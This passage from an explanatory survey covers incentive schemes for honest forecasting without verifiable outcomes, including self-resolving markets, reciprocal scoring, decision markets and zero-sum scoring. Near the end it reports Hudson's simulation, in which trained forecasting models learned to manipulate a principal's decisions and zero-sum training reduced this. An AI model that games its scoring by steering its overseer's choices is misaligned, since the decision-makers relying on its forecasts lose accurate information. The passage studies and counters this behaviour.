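where θ is the true carbon content, s is the amount of drying, and αᵢ is the model's sensitivity to drying. Suppose the true value is 20 grams per kilogram and s is 10. Ignoring noise, a model with a sensitivity of 1 reads 30, and one with a sensitivity of 0.4 reads 24. The readings differ by 6, which is 0.6 times s, so anyone who knows the sensitivities can work out that s is 10 and the true value is 20. If both models had a sensitivity of 1, they would both read 30, exactly as they would for honest soil containing 30 grams.

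The paper's diversity condition is that the sensitivities must not all be equal. When they are equal, no payment rule that uses only the reports can make honesty strictly best for the landowner, unless it sometimes pays honest landowners less for having more carbon. Peer scoring can't help then, because Song and colleagues' peer score depends only on the differences between reports, which stay the same when every report shifts by the same amount. When the sensitivities differ, a suitable penalty on the estimated drying makes honesty best, as long as the people who run the models don't collude.

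To find out whether real models differ enough in their sensitivity to moisture, the researchers trained eight models on 37,280 soil samples from Europe. The most sensitive model responded to moisture about 250 times as strongly as the least sensitive. They then used the measured sensitivities and noise levels to simulate landowners who dry their soil. The table compares the remedy, which estimates carbon and drying together, with an average that gives more weight to the more precise models. Heavy drying here means s is as large as the true carbon content.

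| | Weighted average | Joint estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without drying | 24% | 57% |
| Average error with heavy drying | 61% | 57% |
| Over-crediting with heavy drying | 57% | −1.3% |

The joint estimate removes the profit from cheating, but it more than doubles the error for honest landowners. Errors in both directions may even out for a buyer with thousands of plots, but a landowner with one plot could lose a lot.

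Alternatively, the market could pay by the more accurate average and take a deposit, which the landowner forfeits if the estimated drying is too high. But the drying estimate is so noisy that a test that wrongly flags 5% of honest landowners catches only 7.7% of those whose drying equals 20% of the true carbon content, and 29.4% of those whose drying equals 100%. The deposit must therefore be 36.8 times the gain from cheating in the first case and 4.1 times in the second. On a typical one-hectare plot that would earn an honest landowner $4,269, the market would need a deposit of $17,785 to deter a $483 fraud.

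The remedy also depends on knowing how each model responds to drying. Song and colleagues had no measurements of the same soil wet and dry, so they simulated moisture by altering the spectra. When they ran the trained models directly on the altered spectra, the joint estimate moved much less than the ordinary averages. However, it was 17% to 26% too high throughout because the models were biased. A landowner might also find another treatment that raises every reading by about the same amount, which would bring back the original problem.

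## Can a later forecast settle an earlier one?

The coastal city can't check a sea-level forecast until 2100, but it can keep asking people for forecasts. The last forecaster can read all the earlier forecasts, so their probability should be the best informed. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, use this last probability as the label for scoring the earlier ones. It is not a leave-one-out label, because the last forecaster has read the reports it scores. The design relies on later information to weaken each report's influence on the last forecast.

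### A market that stops at random

The market works like this:

1. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each reads the earlier forecasts, adds what they know, and gives a probability that the sea will rise by more than a metre by 2100.
2. After every forecast, the city ends the market with a small fixed probability α.
3. When the market ends, the last forecast, r, becomes the label.
4. The last k forecasters, including the one who set the label, get a flat fee.
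5. Everyone else earns money for improving on the forecast before theirs.

Someone who moves the forecast from q′ to q earns

r ln(q / q′) + (1 − r) ln[(1 − q) / (1 − q′)]

This is the gain in logarithmic score, averaged as if the event had probability r. Suppose Dana raises the forecast from 0.20 to 0.30. She earns 0.082 points if the last forecast is 0.40 and loses 0.080 if it is 0.10. The city could also run the scheme as an ordinary market where people trade contracts. If the last forecast was 0.40, a contract on "yes" would pay 40 cents, instead of a dollar or nothing.

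Miller and colleagues found that when advisers report in sequence, the last one has no reason to take care. Random stopping deals with this problem because no forecaster knows whether they are near the end. If α is 1/40 and k is 10, the market averages 40 forecasters, and each has a 22% chance of getting the flat fee and a 78% chance of being paid according to accuracy. Alternatively, the city could fill the last k places with people it trusts.

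The scheme also limits what the city can lose. Each person's gain starts where the previous person's ended, so most of the terms cancel when the city adds up the gains. If the market opens at 0.5, the scored forecasters together can't earn more than ln 2 (about 0.693) points, however many of them there are. At $10,000 a point, the city pays at most $6,931 plus the flat fees.

The drawback is that later forecasters have less to earn. Suppose each has an independent signal that is right 70% of the time. If the city scores them, the first expects to earn 0.082 points, the tenth 0.025 and the twenty-first 0.008. Each expected score equals the amount of information that forecaster adds, and a market settled by what the sea actually does would award the same points on average.

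### Two temptations

Suppose the forecast stands at 0.5 and Dana has weak evidence that the sea will rise by more than a metre, which brings her belief to 0.6. Strong evidence would have brought it to 0.8. Later forecasters see only her number, so if she reports 0.8, they will assume her evidence was strong. If the last forecaster then repeated 0.8, Dana would earn 0.193 points, almost ten times the 0.020 she would earn by reporting 0.6. She gains because her exaggeration moves the label she is scored against as well as her own forecast.

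The city could hide her report from the last forecaster, for example by running two separate markets and settling each against the other. Dana could no longer mislead anyone, but the last forecaster would lack her evidence. If the last forecaster had only one signal, right 70% of the time, Dana would expect their forecast to average 0.52. She would do best to report 0.52 herself, which is closer to the prior than her own belief.

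Both temptations weaken as the last forecaster gains independent information that Dana doesn't have. In the table, each extra signal is assumed to be right 70% of the time.

| Independent signals the last forecaster has beyond Dana's | Dana's best report if it is hidden | Dana's expected pay for claiming 0.8 if it is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.163 |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.002 |
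| 20 | 0.59 | −0.054 |

When Dana's report is visible, she earns an average of 0.020 points by reporting honestly, however many signals follow. If the last forecaster believes her honest report, she expects the last forecast to equal her current belief on average, because her belief already accounts for any change she can predict.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove an upper limit on the gap between Dana's belief and her expectation of the last forecast. The limit shrinks exponentially as signals are added. Each extra signal multiplies it by a number that measures how much the signal's probabilities when the answer is yes overlap with its probabilities when the answer is no. For signals that are right 70% of the time, this number is 2√(0.7 × 0.3), or about 0.92.

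Dana no longer profits from exaggerating once there are nine later signals. The general guarantee requires many more because it has to cover every possible lie at every market price. If weak and strong evidence are equally common for forecasters in Dana's position, the formula gives 71 signals, so a city that wanted the full guarantee would have to pay 71 people a flat fee.

### What the market assumes

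The proof that honesty is an equilibrium needs five assumptions:

- Everyone updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule and is neutral about risk, and everyone knows this.
- Everyone starts from the same prior, and everyone knows this too.
- Different signals lead to different beliefs, so later forecasters can work out a person's signal from their forecast.
- Once the true answer is fixed, one person's signal says nothing about another's.
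- Every signal carries at least a minimum amount of information, and none settles the question alone.

Theorists usually make all but the last of these assumptions about markets settled by real outcomes. The fourth is the hardest to believe for sea level. If all the forecasters rely on the same few climate models, 71 forecasts may contain little more information than one, and the market will reward any error they share, as with the advisers who all used one dashboard.

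The market has an advantage over the peer methods, which give an adviser no reason to report evidence that wouldn't change their prediction of a peer's answer. In a market, later forecasters can see Dana's number and infer that she knows something, so even evidence that nobody else has can be worth reporting. But they have to trust the number, because it comes with no explanation. Della Penna adds that an adviser must not choose which later report serves as the label or write the summary that the last forecaster reads.

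The paper is theoretical, and Srinivasan and colleagues say that experiments are the most important next step. Karger, one of its three authors, had already helped test a simpler scheme.

### Two groups that predict each other

In *Reciprocal Scoring*, Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) divide forecasters with strong records into two groups that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other group's median. If a forecaster thinks the other group is careful and unbiased, her best guess at its median is also her best guess at the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, a blog post about the paper, describes the accurate answer as a Schelling point, an answer people can settle on without talking because each expects the others to choose it.

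But forecasters could also coordinate on other answers. Karger and colleagues describe three people forecasting how many deaths pandemics will cause over the next century. Each can say zero without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and they win a prize only if all three agree. Agreeing on any of the three answers is an equilibrium. If one person always does the serious modelling and the others know it, only 500 million remains an equilibrium.

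This argument doesn't carry over well to the scheme they recommend. When pay depends on the median of a dozen people's answers and eleven of them say zero, one conscientious person can't change the median and is paid best for saying zero too. The scheme therefore depends on choosing forecasters who will mostly do the work anyway.

Karger and colleagues discuss a similar difficulty with private information. Suppose a forecaster has read an important untranslated article. If each of 50 people in the other group independently has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But one reader among 50 doesn't move the median without persuading the rest, so they recommend large teams that share information freely. They also suggest requiring visible contributions to the discussion, keeping team membership anonymous and using more than two teams to discourage laziness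 and collusion.

Their first experiment, in June 2021, used questions whose answers would soon be known, such as the price of oil and the number of COVID-19 cases in New York on 30 June. The researchers analysed forecasts from 1,284 people recruited online and randomly assigned to three groups. In one group, the five people whose forecasts came closest to the outcomes won $100 each. In another, the prizes went to those whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of 17 "superforecasters", people who had excelled in an earlier tournament. In the third, the prizes were awarded by lottery. The table gives the typical error in each group, in standard deviations of the lottery group's errors.

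| Group | Central forecasts | Full range of forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Prizes for matching outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| The panel itself | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The group aiming at the panel did about as well on the main measure as the group aiming at the outcome. It did slightly worse on the second measure, and the difference was statistically significant. Both groups beat the lottery group on both measures.

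This is good evidence that amateurs become more accurate when they try to match an expert panel. But the panel's own prizes depended on the outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when two groups each try only to match the other's forecasts.

The second experiment did use two such groups. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen proven forecasters predicted U.S. deaths from COVID-19, first assuming no sudden change in policy, then under each of 13 possible policies, such as a federal mask mandate. The teams had no contact, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order by how many lives each would save in 2020, with a correlation of 0.83.

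Nobody can check most of those forecasts, because the U.S. government didn't adopt the policies as described. The forecasts that assumed no sudden change in policy can be compared with what happened. The teams agreed closely on these, but the forecasts were far too low. The median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, and the actual number was about 379,000. The median forecast for 2021 was about 110,000, and the country had passed that by more than 200,000 before the end of September.

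The teams ranked a three-week stay-at-home order as the most effective single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence that such orders work. Karger and colleagues point out that the order in their study was stricter than most real ones. Other parts of the ranking fit later research better, including the low rank of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 forecasters said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, with an average difference of 15%.

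### The 2022 tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of disasters that could kill a large part of humanity. Every question that would take decades to answer would have a companion question asking forecasters to predict the other team's median forecast. Forecasters could then get a score within days.

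The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The incentives included reciprocal scoring, rewards for persuasive arguments, and rewards for correctly predicting smaller events on the way to a catastrophe. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* describes the exercise as mostly asking people with good track records for their honest impressions, so the tournament's results aren't a clean test of reciprocal scoring.

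By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups were too optimistic about green technology and underestimated progress in AI. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

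The results offer some support for using a median as the label. The participants' median forecasts were about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. But they were no more accurate than a simple extrapolation of existing trends, so on questions like these, a city might get an equally good label from a trend line.

### Predicting opinion instead of the world

An obvious objection is that people paid to predict forecasts will study the forecasters rather than the question. Karger and his co-authors trace reciprocal scoring to a thought experiment by John Maynard Keynes, in which newspaper readers choose the prettiest faces and the winner is whoever comes closest to the average choice. A sensible contestant ignores their own taste and predicts what the others will choose.

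The tournament's superforecasters gave a 2.3% probability to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI did so in July of that year. Suppose a better-informed forecaster had believed the probability was 30%, and the organizers had scored forecasts by their squared distance from the superforecasters' 2.3%. The forecaster would have received a penalty of 0.077 for reporting 30% and none for reporting 2.3%, so they would have scored better by hiding their belief. If the organizers had used the actual outcome instead, the penalty would have been 0.49 for reporting 30% and 0.95 for reporting 2.3%.

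Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock accept that predicting opinions is less solid than predicting outcomes. They call it a "silver standard" and would trust it only where it demonstrably reduces noise or bias in forecasts, or predicts things people can check.

The method does fairly well by that test on short-range questions. Besides the 2021 experiment, the Forecasting Research Institute found that tournament participants who were better at predicting other people's forecasts were also more accurate on short-range questions. It was unclear whether this would hold over longer periods.

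The support is missing for long-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the people who best predicted others' views gave lower estimates of existential risk. These people also tended to be more accurate in the short run, but that does not establish that the risk is low. When the Institute compared short-run accuracy directly with views on long-run risk, the correlations were all close to zero. The first finding could also arise because people often assume that others think as they do. Someone whose own estimate is near the median will then predict the median well without knowing anything special about the risk.

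The city could reasonably use reciprocal scoring to get careful work out of a panel it already trusts, but it shouldn't treat a good score as evidence that someone is right about 2100.

### Paying a crowd according to its joint verdict

The schemes so far compare each person's forecast with someone else's. A principal could instead pay everyone according to the conclusion they reach together. Della Penna shows that the reward for honesty under this scheme shrinks as the group grows.

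Suppose a migration will corrupt a company's dates if exactly one of the old and new systems stores them in local time. Each system has a 50% chance of doing so. Nine advisers inspect the old system and nine others inspect the new one. Each adviser is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The company takes the majority answer for each system and combines the two answers to judge whether the migration will corrupt the dates.

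Now suppose each adviser's payment lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the verdict and, if anyone ever learns it, the truth. An adviser's answer can affect this payment only by changing the majority, which requires the other eight to split four against four. The probability of that is

70 × (0.7 × 0.3)⁴ = 0.136

where 70 is the number of ways to split eight people evenly. The truthful margin, meaning how much more an adviser expects to earn by being honest than by lying, therefore can't exceed 0.136. With 21 advisers per system, it can't exceed 0.031.

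Della Penna compares this with a leave-one-out label. Each adviser earns 1 for matching the majority of the *other* advisers who inspected the same system, with a coin toss if they tie. If μ is the probability that the others' majority is right, the truthful margin is

(2 × 0.7 − 1) × (2μ − 1)

With eight other advisers, the majority is correct 87% of the time, which gives a margin of 0.299. With twenty, it is correct 97% of the time, and the margin is 0.374. As the number of advisers grows, the margin rises towards 0.4 instead of shrinking towards zero. To match that margin with 21 advisers per system, the company would have to multiply the payments based on the verdict by at least 12.

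It might seem that leaving out the adviser's own report makes the difference. In this example it doesn't. Suppose the company pays each adviser for matching the majority of all nine, including themselves:

| Payment | Truthful margin, 9 advisers per system | Truthful margin, 21 advisers per system |
|---|---|---|
| Depends only on the verdict and the truth | At most 0.136 | At most 0.031 |
| 1 for matching the majority of the others | 0.299 | 0.374 |
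| 1 for matching the majority of everyone | 0.299 | 0.374 |

The last two rows are the same because an adviser's own report matters only when the others tie. In a tie, the report creates a majority that agrees with the adviser, whether the adviser is honest or lying, so both strategies gain equally. The margin remains because the company compares each adviser's own answer with the majority. Della Penna's limit for shared verdicts doesn't cover payments based on this comparison, so it doesn't apply to self-resolving markets or reciprocal scoring.

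The leave-one-out result also depends on the even odds. If 80% of systems like the old one store dates in local time, an adviser who finds evidence against local time expects to earn more by hiding it, as Alice did when the company paid for agreement. With eight honest colleagues, the adviser expects to earn 0.60 for saying "local time" and 0.40 for reporting the evidence, and adding more advisers widens the gap.

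Even when the odds are 50-50, advisers who all say "local time" without looking earn 1 every time, while honest advisers average 0.65 with nine advisers per system and 0.69 with 21. The self-resolving market does better here because repeating the previous forecast earns nothing.

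## What if the advice determines which outcome is observed?

When a company uses an adviser's forecasts to choose a contractor, it can score only the forecast for the contractor it hires. The adviser therefore influences which forecast is scored.

Action-neutrality fails when the advice determines which outcome is observed. In an earlier example, an adviser did better by getting the company to hire a contractor who was almost certain to be late. Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave the first formal analysis of this problem in 2010, and later researchers have proposed several ways around their result.

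### Why predictable actions pay better

Suppose contractor A has a 0.5 chance of finishing on time and contractor B has a 0.25 chance. The company will hire whichever gets the higher reported probability. The numbers come from Othman and Sandholm's example, which Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, restates. Under the logarithmic score, an honest adviser gets A hired and expects

0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693

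If the adviser reports 0.2 for A and the true 0.25 for B, the company hires B, and the adviser expects

0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562

Only the number for A is false, and nobody will check it. Any strictly proper score that treats success and failure alike creates the same incentive to misreport, because an honest forecaster's expected score is lowest when success and failure are equally likely and rises as either becomes more likely.

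In *Information Elicitation for Decision Making*, Chen and Kash (2011) report Othman and Sandholm's finding that no score can make honesty about *every* action strictly best if the principal picks its action by a fixed, non-random rule. The forecast for a rejected action is never compared with an outcome, so the adviser can change it without affecting the score as long as the decision stays the same. A principal might want only to make the right choice and get an honest forecast for the action it takes. Hudson reports that Othman and Sandholm showed even this is impossible if the principal always takes the action with the best forecast and the score is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike.

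With a single adviser, the principal can avoid this problem by scoring success and failure asymmetrically. Othman and Sandholm's own solution, which Chen and Kash generalize, gives the adviser 2q − q² points if the chosen action succeeds and −q² if it fails. This is the Brier score plus a bonus of one point for success. An honest adviser now expects a score of p², which is 0.25 if the company hires A and 0.0625 if it hires B, so the adviser prefers that the company hire the better contractor. A smaller bonus wouldn't always work. With a bonus of half a point, the adviser would rather see the company hire someone with no chance of finishing on time than someone with a 0.25 chance.

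### Selling the adviser a share of the result

The bonus makes the adviser want what the company wants. *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) shows that every score that rewards an honest recommendation, apart from some edge cases, works by giving or selling the adviser shares in the principal's project.

Suppose each share pays $1 if the migration finishes on time. The company offers the first share for 1 cent, the second for 2 cents and so on, at the same prices whichever contractor the adviser recommends. If the adviser recommends A, it buys until the price reaches 50 cents and expects a profit of $12.25. If it recommends B, it stops at 25 cents and expects $3.00. The adviser therefore recommends A, and the number of shares it buys reveals how likely it thinks A is to finish on time. The Brier score with the bonus works this way, with a report of q buying 2q shares for a total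 price of q².

The company learns which action is best and how much it can expect to gain from it. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that the company can't strictly reward honesty about anything else in the forecast, such as the risk of a disaster, without damaging the recommendation. Suppose the best action could lead to any of ten outcomes with equal probability, while a bad action always leads to one bad outcome. Under a version of the Brier score that grades the whole forecast, and in which higher scores are better, an honest adviser expects a score of 0.1 for recommending the best action and 1 for recommending the bad one.

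The principal also has to put a value on every possible result. That is easy for a deadline but hard for a migration that could be any combination of late, insecure and expensive. Hudson adds that some outcomes could change what the principal wants or its ability to report honestly. If there are several advisers, none may sell shares short, because an adviser who profits when the project goes badly has a reason to give bad advice.

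Even when forecasts are checked against results, someone must still decide how valuable each result is. If an adviser falsely gives A a 0.1 chance and correctly gives B a 0.25 chance, the company will keep hiring B, and the results will keep agreeing with the forecast for B. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) proves that a single score can strictly reward agreement with what people observe and also favour the forecasts that lead to the most valuable decisions, though the designer still has to specify what counts as valuable.

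### Choosing at random

In 1999, the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which collect forecasts from many people. The principal opens one prediction market for each action, takes the action with the best price, and cancels all bets on the others. As in the self-resolving market, each forecaster can earn money by improving on the previous forecast.

The one-point bonus doesn't help here because each payment is the difference between two scores that both include the bonus, so it cancels. Chen and Kash retell an example in which the market gives A a 0.8 chance of success and B a 0.3 chance. Dana agrees about A but believes B's chance is 0.75. If she reports 0.75, the company hires A and she earns nothing, because she improved only the forecast for B. If she reports 0.81 instead, the company hires B, and she expects to earn 0.45² − 0.06², or about 0.20 points. A later forecaster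 who shares her beliefs has no reason to correct her, because lowering B to 0.75 would get A hired and the correction would earn nothing.

Chen, Kash and colleagues, in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, solve this by giving every action some chance of being chosen. If the principal takes action a with probability dₐ, it divides the score for that action by dₐ and pays nothing for the forecasts about other actions. An adviser's expected payment is then

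Σₐ dₐ × (1/dₐ) × E[S(qₐ, yₐ)] = Σₐ E[S(qₐ, yₐ)]

The probabilities cancel, so the adviser expects the same payment as if the company could try every action and score every forecast. It therefore gains nothing by changing the decision. In the logarithmic example, reporting 0.2 for A instead of 0.5 now lowers the adviser's score by 0.223 points on average, whichever contractor the company is likely to hire. The arithmetic is the same as for auditing one prediction in twenty and multiplying its score by twenty.

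The table shows the cost if the company pays $10,000 per Brier point, finishing on time is worth $100,000, and the adviser honestly reports 0.25 for B.

| Chance of hiring B | Multiplier for B's score | Adviser's loss if B finishes on time | Company's expected loss from sometimes hiring B instead of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | $11,250 | $12,500 |
| 10% | 10 | $56,250 | $2,500 |
| 1% | 100 | $562,500 | $250 |
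| 0.1% | 1,000 | $5,625,000 | $25 |

The less often the company hires the worse contractor, the more the adviser can lose when it does. The company could add a fixed fee to protect the adviser, but it would then bear the risk itself. If the ordinary score could cost the company up to $10,000 and its budget is $1 million, it can't give any action less than a 1% chance. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes a form of insurance that passes this risk to a third party.

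Chen and colleagues prove that a decision market needs the lottery to make honesty strictly best. If an action has no chance of being chosen, and two advisers disagree only about that action, any report has the same expected score for both. The same report is therefore best for both, but it can't be honest for both.

Choosing the action at random keeps forecasters honest only if the payments are also right. Chen and Kash describe a lottery that chooses each action in proportion to its reported probability, with a score that makes a single adviser honest. Suppose a market prices two actions at 0.8 and 0.7. A forecaster who agrees with both prices should leave them unchanged, but under this scheme she does best by moving both to 0.75, so the company can't tell which action is better.

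The hardest part may be keeping the promise to follow the lottery. Even after reading that A is twice as likely to finish on time, the company must choose B if the lottery picks it, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". A longer version of the work, *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), notes that the decision maker can at least read the forecasts before setting the odds. But some actions are too dangerous to take even one time in a thousand. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) still describes using such markets for real decisions as generally a hard problem.

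### When the adviser has a stake in the decision

The lottery only stops advisers from gaining *through the score*. An adviser who takes a referral fee from contractor B still wants B hired. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) makes the general point that random choice is not an available remedy when the agent has its own stake.

Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, instead proposes subtracting the adviser's benefit from its payment. In his example, a mayor must hold a ceremony in either a park or a banquet hall, and asks a weather forecaster related to the hall's owner for the chance of rain. Suppose the mayor will rent the hall if the reported chance is at least 0.4. The forecaster believes it is 0.3 and will get $500 from the owner if the mayor rents the hall. At $10,000 per Brier point, reporting 0.4 lowers the forecaster's expected payment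 by $100, so the forecaster gains $400 overall by lying. If the mayor deducts $500 from the payment whenever she rents the hall, the forecaster instead loses $100 by lying.

Boutilier proves that every payment rule that makes honesty the expert's best choice consists of a proper score minus the expert's benefit from the decision. Such a rule can be expensive. A forecaster who expects the mayor to rent the hall anyway would rather keep the $500 than accept the deal, so the mayor may need to add a fee. To be sure that an expert will take part, the decision maker may have to offer as much as the largest difference the decision could make to the expert.

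It also requires knowing what the expert stands to gain. If the mayor knows each possible benefit only to within δ, the forecaster can gain at most 2δ by lying, or δ if the mayor always uses the same point in the range, such as the middle. If δ is $100 and the mayor uses the middle of each range, a lie that moves the forecast by more than 0.1 can't be profitable. Profitable lies are therefore close to the mayor's threshold, where choosing wrongly costs her little.

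Boutilier's method assumes that everyone will see whether it rains, wherever the mayor holds the ceremony. It can't remove the original temptation to recommend a predictable contractor for the sake of a higher expected score. That expected score depends on the adviser's private beliefs, so the company doesn't know how much to deduct. A company with both problems needs a deduction and one of the other remedies.

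### Forecasting something that doesn't depend on the choice

The company could instead score its advisers against evidence it already has. In *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets*, Wang and Pfeiffer (2023) suppose that the principal (here, the company) has a private signal about one of the actions. The advisers forecast that signal for each action in turn, and the company scores them against it. Hiring A or B can't change a signal received beforehand, so the company can use the forecasts to hire the better contractor every time, with no lottery.

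An adviser earns less this way because the signal is only a rough guide to the outcome. Suppose a contractor is equally likely to succeed or fail, and every signal is right two thirds of the time. An adviser who gets a good signal about A believes that A will succeed with probability 0.67. But the chance that the company also got a good signal is

(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/3) = 0.56

The adviser's forecast therefore moves from 0.50 to 0.56 instead of to 0.67. Under the Brier score, the reward for information is proportional to the square of how far it moves the forecast, so the adviser's reward is a ninth of what it would be if the company scored the forecast against the outcome.

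A principal without a signal can give one adviser a share of the project's result in exchange for that adviser's signal, then score everyone else against that signal. Or it can obtain signals from two advisers using a peer-scoring method such as Dasgupta and Ghosh's. In either case, the people who provide the proxy must not collude with those who forecast it. The signals must also be independent given the outcome, so a mistake that everyone shares would cause the same problem as the misleading dashboard.

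Wang and Pfeiffer tested the version that uses the principal's own signal with simple learning programs that chose between two actions. After about five million rounds, the principal's decisions were as good as those of a model that could see every signal directly. They leave tests with people to future work.

### Making advisers compete

In Hudson's solution, at least two advisers forecast the result of every action. The principal takes the action that received the most favourable forecast from any adviser. Each adviser then earns its own score minus the average of the others' scores, so the payments add up to zero. The solution requires neither a lottery nor a value for every outcome.

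Suppose Alice and Bob both know that A has a 0.5 chance and B a 0.25 chance. If both report 0.2 for A, the company hires B, whose outcome is easier to predict. This raises both scores equally, so each still earns zero. If Bob instead truthfully reports 0.5 for A, the company acts on his more favourable forecast and hires A, and he expects to beat Alice by 0.223 points.

Hudson's proof begins by showing that each adviser's expected payment is exactly zero in any equilibrium. An adviser who reports honestly never has a negative expected payment, because no forecast has a higher expected score than the truth, whichever action the principal takes. Every adviser can therefore expect at least zero, and since the payments add up to zero, none can expect more.

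That rules out two kinds of lie. The first is a forecast so flattering that the principal takes the wrong action. Another adviser could expect to score more than zero by reporting the truth about that action. This wouldn't change the decision, because the principal looks only at the most favourable forecast. The second is a forecast that understates the best action. Another adviser could tell the truth about it, get it chosen and again expect to score more than zero. Neither situation can be an equilibrium, so the principal takes the best action and gets an honest forecast for it. Hudson also proves that among symmetric scores, only zero-sum ones can achieve this.

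Forecasts for rejected actions can still be somewhat wrong. Hudson shows that honesty about every action becomes strictly best if the principal takes an action on which the advisers disagree whenever there is one. But then a tiny error in one forecast could lead the principal to take a bad action. The principal can instead use a lottery over only the actions it would be willing to take, which makes honesty about those actions strictly best.

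If the principal averages the forecasts instead of using the most favourable one, the main result still holds for two advisers. With three or more, if all the others understate an action's value, one honest adviser may be unable to raise the average enough for the principal to choose it. The result then requires either that advisers can change their reports as a group or that the principal occasionally leaves a randomly chosen adviser out of the average.

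All of this assumes that every adviser knows the true probabilities, but a company usually consults several advisers because they know different things. Suppose Bob gives A a 0.5 chance and B a 0.6 chance, while Alice agrees about A but has found out that B's chance is really 0.3. If the company uses the most favourable forecast for each candidate, it ignores her warning and hires B. If it averages the forecasts and Alice is honest, B's average is 0.45 and the company hires A, but Alice earns nothing because she and Bob gave A the same chance. If she reports 0.3 for A as well, the company hires B and she expects to beat Bob by 0.09 Brier points. Like Dana, she can earn money from what she knows about B only if the company hires B.

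Hudson lists differing information as a question for future work, and considers it less worrying when both forecasts come from the same model.

Collusion is another weakness, because advisers who agree on a lie can score as well as if they were all honest. If Alice and Bob both take referral fees from B and both understate A, each scores zero, the same as if both were honest. Either could gain 0.223 points by breaking the agreement, but a large enough fee, or the prospect of further fees, would outweigh that gain.

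Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. The simulated principal had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions with better forecasts. Hudson trained the forecasting models to account for how their forecasts affected the principal's choice.

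With ordinary scoring, the models became very accurate about whichever action the principal took, but their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the principal's results stopped improving. With zero-sum scoring, both kinds of accuracy increased, and the principal's results kept improving. In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate the principal. Zero-sum training between two slightly different versions of a model reduced the manipulation faster and further than removing the reward for it. The two versions came from randomly switching off parts of the same network, so this was only a mild test of what happens when advisers have different information.

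### What a conditional price measures

A decision market can also mislead a principal even when every forecaster is honest. Its prices estimate how often things go well when the principal takes an action, but the principal needs to know whether the action would make things go better.

Suppose the company can bring in an emergency team to help with a migration. Half of old systems are in good condition and half are in bad condition. The team improves the chance of finishing on time in both cases:

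| Condition of the old system | With the team | Without the team |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Bad | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Average | 0.7 | 0.5 |

The company inspects each system privately before deciding. It brings in the team for 90% of the systems in bad condition and 10% of those in good condition. Traders don't see the inspection, but they know these habits. If they hear that the company has hired the team, they conclude that the system is probably in bad condition. The right price for finishing on time with the team is therefore

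0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.54

and the right price without it is

0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.74

The team raises the chance of success by 0.2 on average, but the prices suggest that the team lowers it by 0.2. More traders or better incentives wouldn't correct this, because 0.54 and 0.74 are accurate answers to the question the bets pay on.

The weights that Chen and colleagues use can correct this. For each system, the company would divide the payment by the actual probability, after the inspection, of the decision it made. When it hires the team, that probability is 0.9 for a system in bad condition and 0.1 for one in good condition. The rarer cases then count for more, and the best forecasts become 0.7 and 0.5. But the company has to leave every decision partly to chance and disclose the odds truthfully. A simpler option is to let a coin decide in a few randomly chosen cases and cancel all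 bets on the rest. Traders then have little reason to study a question, because their bets will probably be cancelled. The blogger Dynomight acknowledges in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that solutions exist but calls them "painful".

Advice determines which outcome is observed under futarchy, where an organization or country chooses the policies that betting markets favour. In 2015, Anders_H used an imaginary U.S. presidential election in *Prediction Markets are Confounded* to show how such a government could make the wrong choice. A later essay, *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern*, adds that traders can profit by betting on how well the organization is doing regardless of the policy, while the organization is harmed by the bad policies.

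One reply is that the distortion comes from the private inspection. If the company based its decision only on what traders knew when they bet, they would learn nothing new about the system from its choice, and the prices would be 0.7 and 0.5. But the company would then have to ignore its inspection or publish the results before traders bet. Publishing is often better. If traders knew that the system was in bad condition, they would price success at 0.5 with the team and 0.2 without it, and the company could see that the team was worth hiring.

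Publishing doesn't help if someone sets out to exploit the rule. In asset futarchy, people trade an asset on the condition that a proposal passes or on the condition that it fails, and the proposal passes if the "pass" price is higher. *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes ways for a proposer to raise the "pass" price without creating matching value for the asset's holders. It concludes that a robust version can't yet run without human reviewers.

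## What if a forecast changes the event it forecasts?

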